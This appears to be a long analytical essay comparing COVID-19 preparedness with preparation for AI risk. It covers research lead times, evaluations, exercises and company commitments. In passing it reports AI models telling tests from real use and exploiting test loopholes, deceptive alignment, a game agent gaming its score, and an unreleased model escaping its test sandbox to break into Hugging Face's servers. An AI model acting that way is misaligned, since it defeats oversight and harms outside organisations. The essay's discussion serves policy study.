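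The goal of having vaccines within 100 days has led to more progress so far. The G7 backed it in 2021 and extended it to tests and treatments. Meeting the goal for vaccines depends heavily on a library of prototype vaccines for the roughly 25 families of viruses known to infect people. CEPI asked for $3.5 billion for five years of work, including the library, and had raised just over $1.5 billion by the end of its funding conference in March 2022.

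In two outbreaks since then, vaccination began within days because researchers had already developed a candidate vaccine for each virus and made doses of it. Rwanda announced an outbreak of Marburg virus on 27 September 2024 and began vaccinating health workers with an experimental vaccine nine days later. Uganda announced an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, on 30 January 2025 and began a vaccine trial four days later.

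Neither outbreak lasted long enough to show whether the vaccine worked. Both viruses were also well known, and a few thousand doses were enough. If a new virus spread around the world, developers would have to adapt a prototype, test it and make billions of doses, which nobody has yet done in close to 100 days.

### Was almost nothing learned?

*Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the pessimistic case mainly by comparing promised money with actual money:

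- In 2022 the Biden administration proposed $88.2 billion for pandemic preparedness, but Congress did not pass it. The post finds only about $770 million that followed.
- The European Union promised about €4.5 billion for its new health emergency authority, HERA, for 2022 to 2027. Annual funding fell from €1.28 billion to €0.36 billion.
- The Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare, received $3.1 billion, slightly more than the $3 billion pledged, but still had a gap of $1 billion.

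Only the American figure clearly supports the post's title. The post puts HERA's total at €3.28 billion, but the four yearly amounts it lists add up to about €3.64 billion. Two more years at the latest yearly amount, which is the lowest of the four, would bring the total to about €4.4 billion, close to the amount promised. A commenter on the post pointed out that the American programme never existed, so nobody could have abandoned it. On that view, there may never have been much political demand for preparedness, even in 2022. This fits Healy and Malhotra's findings better than the idea that people cared and then forgot.

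Another commenter objected that failing to fund something is different from failing to learn. Scientists and regulators now know how to run huge trials quickly, how to make billions of doses of mRNA vaccine and where to put the prolines in a coronavirus spike. They will keep most of this knowledge whatever happens to budgets.

Physical capacity has had a more mixed record. Before 2020, health officials tested sewage mainly for polio. During the pandemic, many countries began testing it for the coronavirus, which helps track infections even when few people take tests. The American sewage-testing network now also tracks other diseases, including influenza and measles, but in 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the network's budget from about $125 million a year to $25 million. England stopped its national coronavirus sewage programme in 2022. But the European Union included health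 monitoring in its revised urban wastewater law in 2024, which should make the monitoring harder to drop.

British vaccine factories show the value of a regular customer. In 2022 the government sold its unfinished Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre to an American company, Catalent, which soon halted the work. That December the government signed a ten-year partnership with Moderna, which built a plant in Oxfordshire to supply the NHS. The plant opened in 2025 and could produce up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic. Nichola Brook, a solicitor for bereaved families, said in April 2026 that the country was less able to make vaccines than at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic (IBTimes UK, *Why the UK is Now Less Equipped for a Pandemic Than Before*). Her claim seems wrong for mRNA vaccines, which the UK could not make at all in 2020, though it now relies heavily on one company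 for them.

IBTimes UK also reports a YouGov poll of 1,006 NHS staff, in which 69% were not confident that the UK could deal with another pandemic and none thought the NHS was very well prepared. The poll measured confidence rather than capacity, but these are the people who would have to use the equipment.

So the claim that almost nothing was learned is too strong for science and manufacturing, but much closer to the truth for American spending specifically on pandemics. The post also argues that many people drew the opposite lesson, that vaccines don't work or that governments can't be trusted. There is evidence of this shift in law as well as opinion. By early 2023 the *Washington Post* had counted at least 30 American states that had passed laws since 2020 limiting the powers of public health authorities. Supporters of these laws think officials went too far during COVID-19 and that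 elected politicians should make such decisions. Whether or not they are right, health officials in those states would begin the next pandemic with fewer powers than they had in March 2020.

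## The argument from COVID-19 to AI and the objections to it

AI safety researchers were drawing lessons from the pandemic within months of the first lockdowns. Many were pessimistic. They reasoned that governments had mishandled a danger experts had described for decades, and would probably do no better with one nobody had ever seen. Others think the two cases are too different to compare, but some of them still want early preparation.

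### Slow takeoff and the lessons of 2020

A 2020 essay on a forum for AI safety researchers set out the comparison between COVID-19 and AI. It concerned "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, so the takeoff is slow only relative to more sudden scenarios.

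If AI develops this gradually, people should be able to learn from problems with weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger is serious. According to the essay, governments had the same chances with COVID-19 and mostly missed them. They knew about SARS but did not plan for a virus that spreads without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month while the virus spread in China, but few used it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. Agreement also came late, and some people were still comparing the virus to flu in March 2020. Dismissing the danger seemed prudent, and people who wanted earlier action seemed to be panicking.

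The author expected much the same with AI and doubted that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved. The author acknowledged that the argument was speculative and said the pandemic had changed their view of AI risk only slightly.

In the most important reply, one commenter noted that most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for COVID-19, but a slow AI takeoff might leave several years. The same commenter conceded that AI might never produce a crisis that makes governments hurry. This is a large concession, because several years of visible progress are little use if decision-makers aren't persuaded until the last few months.

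This commenter had also suggested that governments failed because COVID-19 brought so many new problems. In response, others listed failures that involved nothing new, such as American regulators delaying tests, and the commenter accepted that novelty did not explain them.

Another reader thought AI would be much harder to overlook than a virus because it would be doing valuable work everywhere, as obviously as cars do, long before it became dangerous. The author replied that people can notice useful AI without expecting dangerous AI. Someone whose household robot has never tried to take over the world may conclude that no robot will. So far the author seems to be right. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. People still disagree about the risks.

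AI also differs from pandemics in that a dangerous AI system exists only if someone builds it, while nobody can stop new viruses from appearing. Governments could therefore try to stop anyone from building one. But companies make money from more capable AI, whereas no industry wanted COVID-19 to spread.

### The comparison in 2026

The comparison reached a much wider public in February 2026 through *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), an essay by Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells AI writing tools. Shumer asked readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas, and said AI was in the same "this seems overblown" phase. His essay is mostly about jobs. He advises people to practise with AI for an hour a day and build up savings, which might help them keep working but would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

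The analogy itself started the argument, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper. The technology broadcaster John Coogan objected that COVID-19 cases followed a logistic curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off (Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*). He expects AI to affect society in a series of such curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. On a logistic curve the growth rate is

r × (1 − N/K)

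where r is the initial rate, N is the current number and K is the ceiling. When N has reached a tenth of K, growth is still at 90% of its initial rate, so people on the early part of the curve can hardly tell that it will level off. COVID-19 killed millions of people before it did. Coogan's point about bottlenecks is better, and Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, makes a similar one. The virus was "indifferent to human institutions", while AI has to get through markets, regulation, procurement and the inertia of large organisations.

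In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply to Shumer, Chilson and Frazier (2026) object that the comparison creates fear, which they think pressures legislators to restrict a useful technology. They add that people's behaviour in 2020 was badly calibrated even for a pandemic. Both work with the Abundance Institute and want fewer limits on AI, but overreaction does real harm, and advocates of early action should take that into account.

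These objections work best against Shumer's claims about jobs, because a company needs months or years to reorganise around AI. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers does not face that delay.

### Which premises COVID-19 supports

The argument for preparing early for dangerous AI needs several premises:

1. Some useful safeguards take longer to build than the warning is likely to last.
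2. Decision-makers often act late even on good evidence, so they are unlikely to make up the lost time.
3. There is a real chance that developers will build AI systems able to cause a catastrophe.
4. Some safeguards that people can start on now would work against those systems, although nobody knows their exact form.
5. Those safeguards are worth their cost, including any harm they do.

If all five are true, governments and companies should start on such safeguards before the evidence has persuaded most people.

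| Premise | Evidence from COVID-19 | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Long lead times | Strong for masks and vaccines | How long AI safeguards take to build |
| 2. Late decisions | Strong, with exceptions such as Taiwan and South Korea | Whether AI companies respond faster than governments |
| 3. Dangerous AI | None | Evidence about AI itself |
| 4. Safeguards that carry over | Mixed, since the MERS spike design carried over and much influenza planning did not | Whether methods that work on today's systems will work on later ones |
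| 5. Worth the cost | Good for cheap preparations, uncertain for expensive ones | The costs and side effects of each safeguard |

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, and facts about viruses can't settle it. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is impossible can accept the whole history of masks and vaccines without changing their mind. But the comparison is an answer to people who accept that future systems might be dangerous and think preparation can wait because present ones are not.

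### The evidence dilemma

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first edition (2025) discusses the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems, and describes its probability as particularly contested. If the risk is substantial, dealing with it will take a lot of advance work on technical safety, testing and government capacity. The report warns that waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time for this work, at least if AI progress is extremely fast and "deceptive alignment", in which a system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, is common.

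The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Bengio and colleagues warn that a government that acts too soon may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions", while one that waits for firm proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. They recommend no particular policy. Acting prematurely may do more than waste money, because a bad policy can stay in place for years. Britain had both problems. It lost February 2020 by waiting, and it entered the pandemic with a 2011 influenza strategy that it did not replace until 2026.

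*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that acting too late is often worse than acting too early. When a harm spreads exponentially, each delay multiplies the damage, while the burdens of acting early usually just add up. On this view, a regulator might tighten safety standards after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, rather than wait for the final results. Britain's first COVID-19 wave fits the pattern, since a week's delay let infections multiply, while locking down a week early would have meant roughly one more week of lockdown.

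The argument is weaker for AI harms that don't spread as a virus does. A flawed system for assessing insurance claims doesn't copy itself the way a computer worm does. The harm from early action can also grow with time, for example if a rule drives small companies out of the market and leaves a few large ones in control.

### No past AI catastrophes to count

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe. A good estimate needs either a record of similar events, as with car accidents, or a precise model, as with poker. AI risk has neither, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their answers often differ by orders of magnitude. In the discussion of the 2020 essay, for example, one participant put the chance that AI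 would end civilisation, or something similar, at about 75%, while another had thought the usual view among the most prominent researchers was 1% to 10%. Pandemics do have a historical record, but it is short, with only four influenza pandemics in about a century.

Governments have acted before on dangers with no such record. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites early research on the ozone layer and global warming, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone. The United States banned most aerosols containing them in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. However, the chemists had a well-tested theory of how these gases react, close to the precise model that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. AI researchers have nothing as reliable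 for predicting what a more capable system will do.

A cheap safeguard may not need a precise probability at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that one costs $100 million a year and would avoid 5% of the damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe, or $500 billion. It is worth paying for if the chance of the catastrophe in a given year is more than

$100 million / $500 billion = 0.02%

or one in 5,000. People who put the chance at 0.1% and at 5% could both agree to buy it.

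Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. If a safeguard might make things worse, a higher probability of catastrophe is no argument for it. So the break-even calculation is useful mainly for measures unlikely to backfire, such as better reporting of accidents.

### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

By 2020, scientists knew how coronaviruses enter cells and which shape of the spike protein a vaccine should contain. Nobody can describe a catastrophic AI system in as much detail, so it is hard to know what to build in advance.

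The commenter who expected years of warning thought this mattered less than it seems. They argued that the effects of misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) would get much worse as systems grew more powerful, but the underlying causes would stay largely the same, so researchers could find and fix them in weaker systems. A critic replied that some problems might not appear in weaker systems. For example, an AI might learn to value humans and later come to understand the world in terms of atoms, with no clear way to apply its old values.

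The two could not agree on what counts as having already encountered a problem. In one well-known experiment, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. If the problem is described as a fault in one game with one training method, fixing it would help with almost nothing else, but if it is described as AI failing to benefit people, a solution would solve everything. A useful lesson has to lie between these, for example that systems trained to maximise a score may do so in ways their designers did not want. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the same experiment and conclude that agents designed like this would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

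A lesson from today's AI should carry over to later systems if the cause of the problem stays the same. The two-proline change developed for MERS also worked for COVID-19 because the two viruses' spike proteins refold in much the same way. Isolating people once they fell ill, the method used against SARS, failed against COVID-19 because the disease also spread from people without symptoms.

There is already some reason to worry about that. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A safeguard could therefore pass every test and still fail in real use. But researchers discovered this behaviour in existing systems before it had caused a catastrophe, as the optimistic commenter expected.

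### Preparing for the wrong danger

An AI law could fail as Britain's influenza plan did, by focusing on one form of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of rules that label a whole field, such as hiring or insurance, as high-risk. Tasks within a field range from making decisions about people to reading text from scanned forms, and they may differ more than the fields do. The industry also changes quickly, and rules written for one arrangement of developers and users can put duties on companies that cannot carry them out.

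Britain would not have done better by waiting than it did with its influenza plan, though. Preparations for a broader class of threats, such as platform technologies and the adapted hibernated studies, worked well in 2020. Even some narrow preparation helped, such as the influenza trial that fed into RECOVERY. For AI, the equivalent of the broader preparations would be measures that help against several dangers at once, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

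It is hard to tell whether general preparations are good enough. Officials can count how many masks are in date, but they have no similar test for "technical expertise in government". A government that makes only general preparations for AI could easily believe it is ready when it is not, as Britain did before COVID-19.

### Research that adds to the danger

Some research meant to prevent pandemics might cause one. In 2011 two groups of scientists announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" research say it helps scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics say the knowledge is not worth the risk of an accident. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, and some scientists and intelligence agencies think it came from a laboratory.

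AI research has a similar problem. To find out whether a system can do something dangerous, testers often have to let it try. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes how an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a July 2026 test of its hacking abilities and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Safety research can also speed up the industry indirectly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that training chatbots to avoid harmful or biased answers was instrumental in turning them into commercial products.

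The objection is serious, but it applies to a minority of preparations. Stockpiling masks, for example, cannot start an outbreak. Testing an AI model also differs from a gain-of-function experiment, which creates a new virus. The model already exists, and a company that decides against testing it still has the model but knows less about it. For such tests, the objection is mainly an argument for much better containment. It is stronger against research that deliberately gives a system a dangerous ability it would otherwise lack.

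### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system's effects depend on what people let it do, and that organisations are slow to hand over important work. Their case doesn't depend on AI staying weak, so it is stronger than some sceptics' earlier claims that AI could not do particular tasks, which new systems kept disproving. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects transformative effects to take decades and says of preparation for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track".

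On misalignment, they argue that a company won't let a system make consequential decisions until it has done well in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, the company would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it more power. They accept that AI systems can deceive people, but regard this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception. If these methods fail, good cybersecurity and human control over important decisions should still limit the damage.

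They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. The distinction is useful but doesn't by itself justify waiting. Astronomers can wait for better measurements if these will arrive with enough time left to build a spacecraft and deflect the asteroid. Otherwise, someone has to start building before knowing whether the asteroid will hit.

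*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects at first do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. COVID-19 is a fair example of how early numbers can mislead, since few cases were known outside China in early February 2020.

The July 2026 incident is a more direct problem for the argument from adoption, because the unreleased model caused harm during the testing that is supposed to come before customers get access. Lawfare observes that OpenAI described its models as so capable that they forced their way out, which makes its apology also an advertisement. Sceptics can reasonably answer that if the cause was closer to ordinary bad security, the remedy is better security, as Narayanan and Kapoor would say. But a company's failure to contain a system during a test is also a reason to doubt that tests can be relied on.

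In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption protects jobs but does not protect against misuse, because attackers can skip the adoption process. They still oppose most restrictions on what AI companies may release. Such restrictions limit people's freedom before there is clear evidence of harm, and burden companies rather than criminals. They also provide only a short delay, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in "resilience", for example by securing the computers of hospitals, schools and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

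This position supports starting early. If a dangerous ability spreads within months, a hospital has months of warning at most, but replacing its old computer systems will probably take years. The sceptics and the people who fear a catastrophe could therefore agree on much of the preparation. They disagree about open models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour these because defenders can use them too, but they admit that this policy might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they see no compromise that would satisfy both sides.

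The main weakness of resilience is that it depends on governments doing patient, unglamorous work across many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the American government is bad at this and that critics have long accused governments of underinvesting in pandemic prevention. Their record before 2020 gives little reason to expect governments to do better with AI unless something forces them to.

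### Would a warning shot bring action?

A 2022 essay argued that a limited AI disaster probably wouldn't change much, though many people hope it would force action on AI risks. In early 2021, its author had urged people to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI and to seek a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research. By the author's account, campaigners had achieved almost nothing, even though the author thought a ban should have been comparatively easy to win. COVID-19 had just killed millions of people, governments paid for much of the research, and few people had a stake in continuing it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

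The essay considered two reasons for hope. Governments might need to do only a little to make AI go well, or sensible advisers might have more influence once they were older and more senior. The author was unconvinced by the first and had some sympathy for the second, but doubted that good advisers make much difference.

*Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*, the post about missing preparedness money, reaches a similar conclusion. It calls pandemics "easy mode" because they come with repeated warnings, most of them mild, whereas AI might come with only one. In *Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19?*, Joi (2026) reports similar worries from a researcher who studies warnings and thinks that urgency is fading and people are coming to see the risks as normal.

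The best reply to the 2022 essay is that COVID-19 is only one case, and governments have done better in others. They fixed the "millennium bug" in computers before 2000, and the United States paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War and set up a system to track asteroids. The commenter who listed these cases suggested several factors that make governments more likely to act, including a danger that threatens decision-makers personally, harm concentrated at one moment and a remedy that already exists. An AI incident might have some of these features. A defender of the essay answered that controlling advanced AI is harder than any of the problems listed, so governments would need to do better than they ever have.

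Others thought the essay's pessimism was premature. One commenter with experience of policy work said that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major reform, citing an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped Medicare, the American health programme for older people, gain the power to negotiate drug prices. Restrictions on gain-of-function research have since followed a similar timetable, and now amount to more than "approximately nothing", though they fall well short of a worldwide ban. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous experiments of this kind in China and some other countries, and to suspend them in the United States until new rules were ready.

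Timing may explain some of the failure after COVID-19. Peter (2025) asked an online forum about it in *Has anyone done research on why Covid-19 didn't become a bigger warning*. David Manheim replied that global health organisations had been too busy fighting the virus to look beyond it until about mid-2021, and that the opportunity had gone by the time anyone was working seriously on a pandemic treaty. Another reply described "pandemic fatigue" in the American government, which had already spent a huge amount and had other priorities. These are personal accounts rather than research, but they are consistent with South Korea's quick reforms after MERS, which began while the public was still angry.

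This suggests preparing a response before a warning incident occurs, much as British researchers had protocols on file before the pandemic. A government that starts drafting an AI law after an incident may finish after voters have lost interest. An incident could also change how AI developers behave even if governments do nothing.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), people had often dismissed predictions of such incidents as hypothetical or alarmist, and some experts thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would create enough pressure for new policy. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, released little radiation, but it led regulators to tighten safety rules across the industry. It worked as a warning shot, although supporters of nuclear power think the reaction went too far and left the country burning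 more coal.

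## AI preparations in 2026 compared by kind

By late 2026 people were already making most of the same kinds of preparation for AI: long-term research, ways of measuring the danger, rehearsals, promises and emergency responses. Some of these had an early test that summer, when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, were involved in several incidents in which they got into other organisations' systems or acted against people outside their tests.

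### Research that takes years

By one person's rough estimates, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 worked on technical research and 500 on policy and other work. A separate count of papers, which used a language model to classify them by title and abstract, found 9 on the safety of advanced AI in 2019 and 954 in 2026. Dedicated safety organisations or funders had supported 5 of the 9 but only 150 of the 954, so most of the growth came from papers without such support. mRNA vaccines likewise owed much to scientists who were not preparing for a pandemic.

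Spending is harder to count, because the leading AI companies employ many of the researchers and don't publish what they spend on them. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in one call for proposals in early 2025. That is about four times what the US government spent in an average year before 2020 on the research behind mRNA vaccines, though the vaccine figure leaves out research that failed.

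Interpretability is a good example of research with a long lead time. Its aim is to work out what an AI model is computing from the numbers inside it, which might reveal a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The work has built up in steps:

1. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, showed how an image-recognition network combined detectors for wheels and windows into a detector for cars. They also found single neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, which made the network much harder to read.
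2. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used small networks to show how this could happen. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them.
3. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to separate the overlapping concepts. They found more than 4,000 in a tiny language model with only 512 neurons in the layer they studied.
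4. In 2024 they extracted millions of concepts from a commercial model. When they strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing the bridge into its answers.
5. In 2025 they traced how such concepts led to one another inside a model, and got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Most of these steps depended on the one before, just as vaccine researchers had to see the prefusion shape of a protein before they could stabilise it. Companies can reassign staff quickly after a scare. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, and grew faster after the July attack on Hugging Face. But extra staff can't do the fifth step until someone has done the third.

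In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose advanced AI within five to ten years. He also thought AI equivalent to a country of geniuses might arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both guesses are right, the method will come three to nine years too late. Anthropic set itself the faster goal of being able to detect most problems in models by 2027.

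Interpretability research could also fail. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and it made research on them a lower priority. Interpretability researchers also need methods that still work on the next model, because companies replace their models every few months. Vaccine researchers did not have this problem, since the biology of cells stayed the same while they studied mRNA.

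### How METR measures AI, and why its tasks ran out

Governments that want to act before AI becomes dangerous need to know how capable it is. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff pay skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then give an AI model the same tasks and fit a curve to its results. One way to write the curve is

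P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model itself usually finishes much faster.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gives a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and reports that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Going from 110 minutes to 16 hours takes about 3.1 doublings, which at that pace would have lasted until early 2027. But the doubling time had shortened to about four months, which moves the date up to spring 2026. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's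 Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

To find the length of task at which a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. METR (2026) had 228 tasks in its January set, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer. Suppose, to simplify, that all 31 took exactly 16 hours and that a model passed about half. The standard error of its pass rate would be

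√(0.5 × 0.5 / 31) ≈ 9 percentage points

If b is 1, a pass rate of 41% implies a horizon of 11 hours and a pass rate of 59% implies 23 hours. METR runs each task six times, but this helps less than one might expect because a model tends to pass some tasks every time and fail others every time.

The human times are also uncertain. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It also estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. The trend is easier to trust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor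 of 2.3 in either direction.

METR had known it would need longer tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. METR published results from a set of longer tasks on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). At a doubling time of four months, the best horizons would have roughly tripled in the 196 days between the notice about 16 hours and that post.

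Longer tasks also take longer to prepare. If three experts attempt each of 30 tasks, METR has to pay for 90 hours of work if each task takes an hour, and 3,600 if each takes a 40-hour week. Testing for COVID-19 didn't have this problem, because a good test designed in January 2020 still worked in March however far the virus had spread.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the new tasks, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could do work that takes a person about a week. Models were worse at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). This weakens the hope that AI will do the safety research in time. If AI speeds up coding more than it speeds up the design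 of good tests, it could shorten the warning time more than the lead time.

Ramez Naam, a sceptic about fast AI progress, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He relies on figures from inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates imply a horizon of a few hours, not a week. Much of the gap probably comes from METR's preference for self-contained tasks with clear answers, which are rare in real jobs. Naam's objection is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a one-week horizon can replace an employee for a week. But OpenAI's 46% was up from 23% in March, so its figures also show rapid progress.

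Measurement needs trained staff as well as tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, is the closest equivalent to the testing system South Korea built after MERS. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute published findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April. No other government organisation outside the US had access to the model for safety testing. The institute needed Anthropic's permission to test Mythos, whereas South Korean laboratories could test any patient who came to them.

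### Emergency exercises

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held what was billed as the government's first exercise for an AI security incident in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the agency did not reveal which incident the participants rehearsed, which is normal for such exercises. CISA planned to put the lessons in a playbook and test it in a second exercise, according to SecurityWeek. It held that exercise in September and published the playbook in January 2025.

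This compares well with Britain's slow reporting on Exercise Pegasus. CISA was responsible for the lessons and acted on them. But the playbook is mainly a guide to sharing information about cyberattacks, and companies can choose whether to take part.

A later set of exercises came closer to what happened in 2026. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the first half, criminals used a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second half, another developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost most of its influence.

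The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They also had no trustworthy way to judge the model's risks without the developer's help. Their priorities included agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, independent technical staff, and reviews of how exposed government systems were to attack. The published summary lists no responsible ministry or deadline for any of these, so they could easily be neglected, like most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus, which the UK had still not completed when COVID-19 arrived. The findings came out on 1 July 2026, ten days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

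Research institutes have run smaller exercises. The Institute for Security and Technology held one at a symposium in Washington in April 2025, which it describes in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). A workshop like this can train the people who attend, but it can't give a government department a task. Written advice can't do that either. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends, among other things, that governments and developers foster "robust safety cultures", but it would be hard to check whether anyone had followed that recommendation.

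### Promises to pause and to let outsiders check

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause work on more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge, so it would no longer have to stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The usual defence is that a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones overtake it. A company can promise to pause while it is comfortably ahead, but it is most likely to abandon that promise in a close race, when safety work is also under the most pressure. Britain's just-in-time contracts for protective equipment had a similar weakness, since they suited only a local emergency.

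Anthropic's policy still contains a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's own research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. Before then, Anthropic plans to monitor its internal AI development more closely and make its models harder to steal. In August 2026 it said it did not believe it had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to check.

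Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the work. Their report, published on 5 November, estimates that scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* sets out. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI's own contribution is

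1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the earlier pace

which is just short of the threshold. But the range of 1.5 to 2.8 gives anything from 1.4 to 2.4. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the line, according to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A commitment that depends on such an uncertain number leaves the company a lot of room to decide when it applies.

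Outsiders can't settle the question either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers, though METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff access much like an employee's, but that the arrangement falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. METR's report is better than the company's assurance alone, but readers still have to take much of it on trust.

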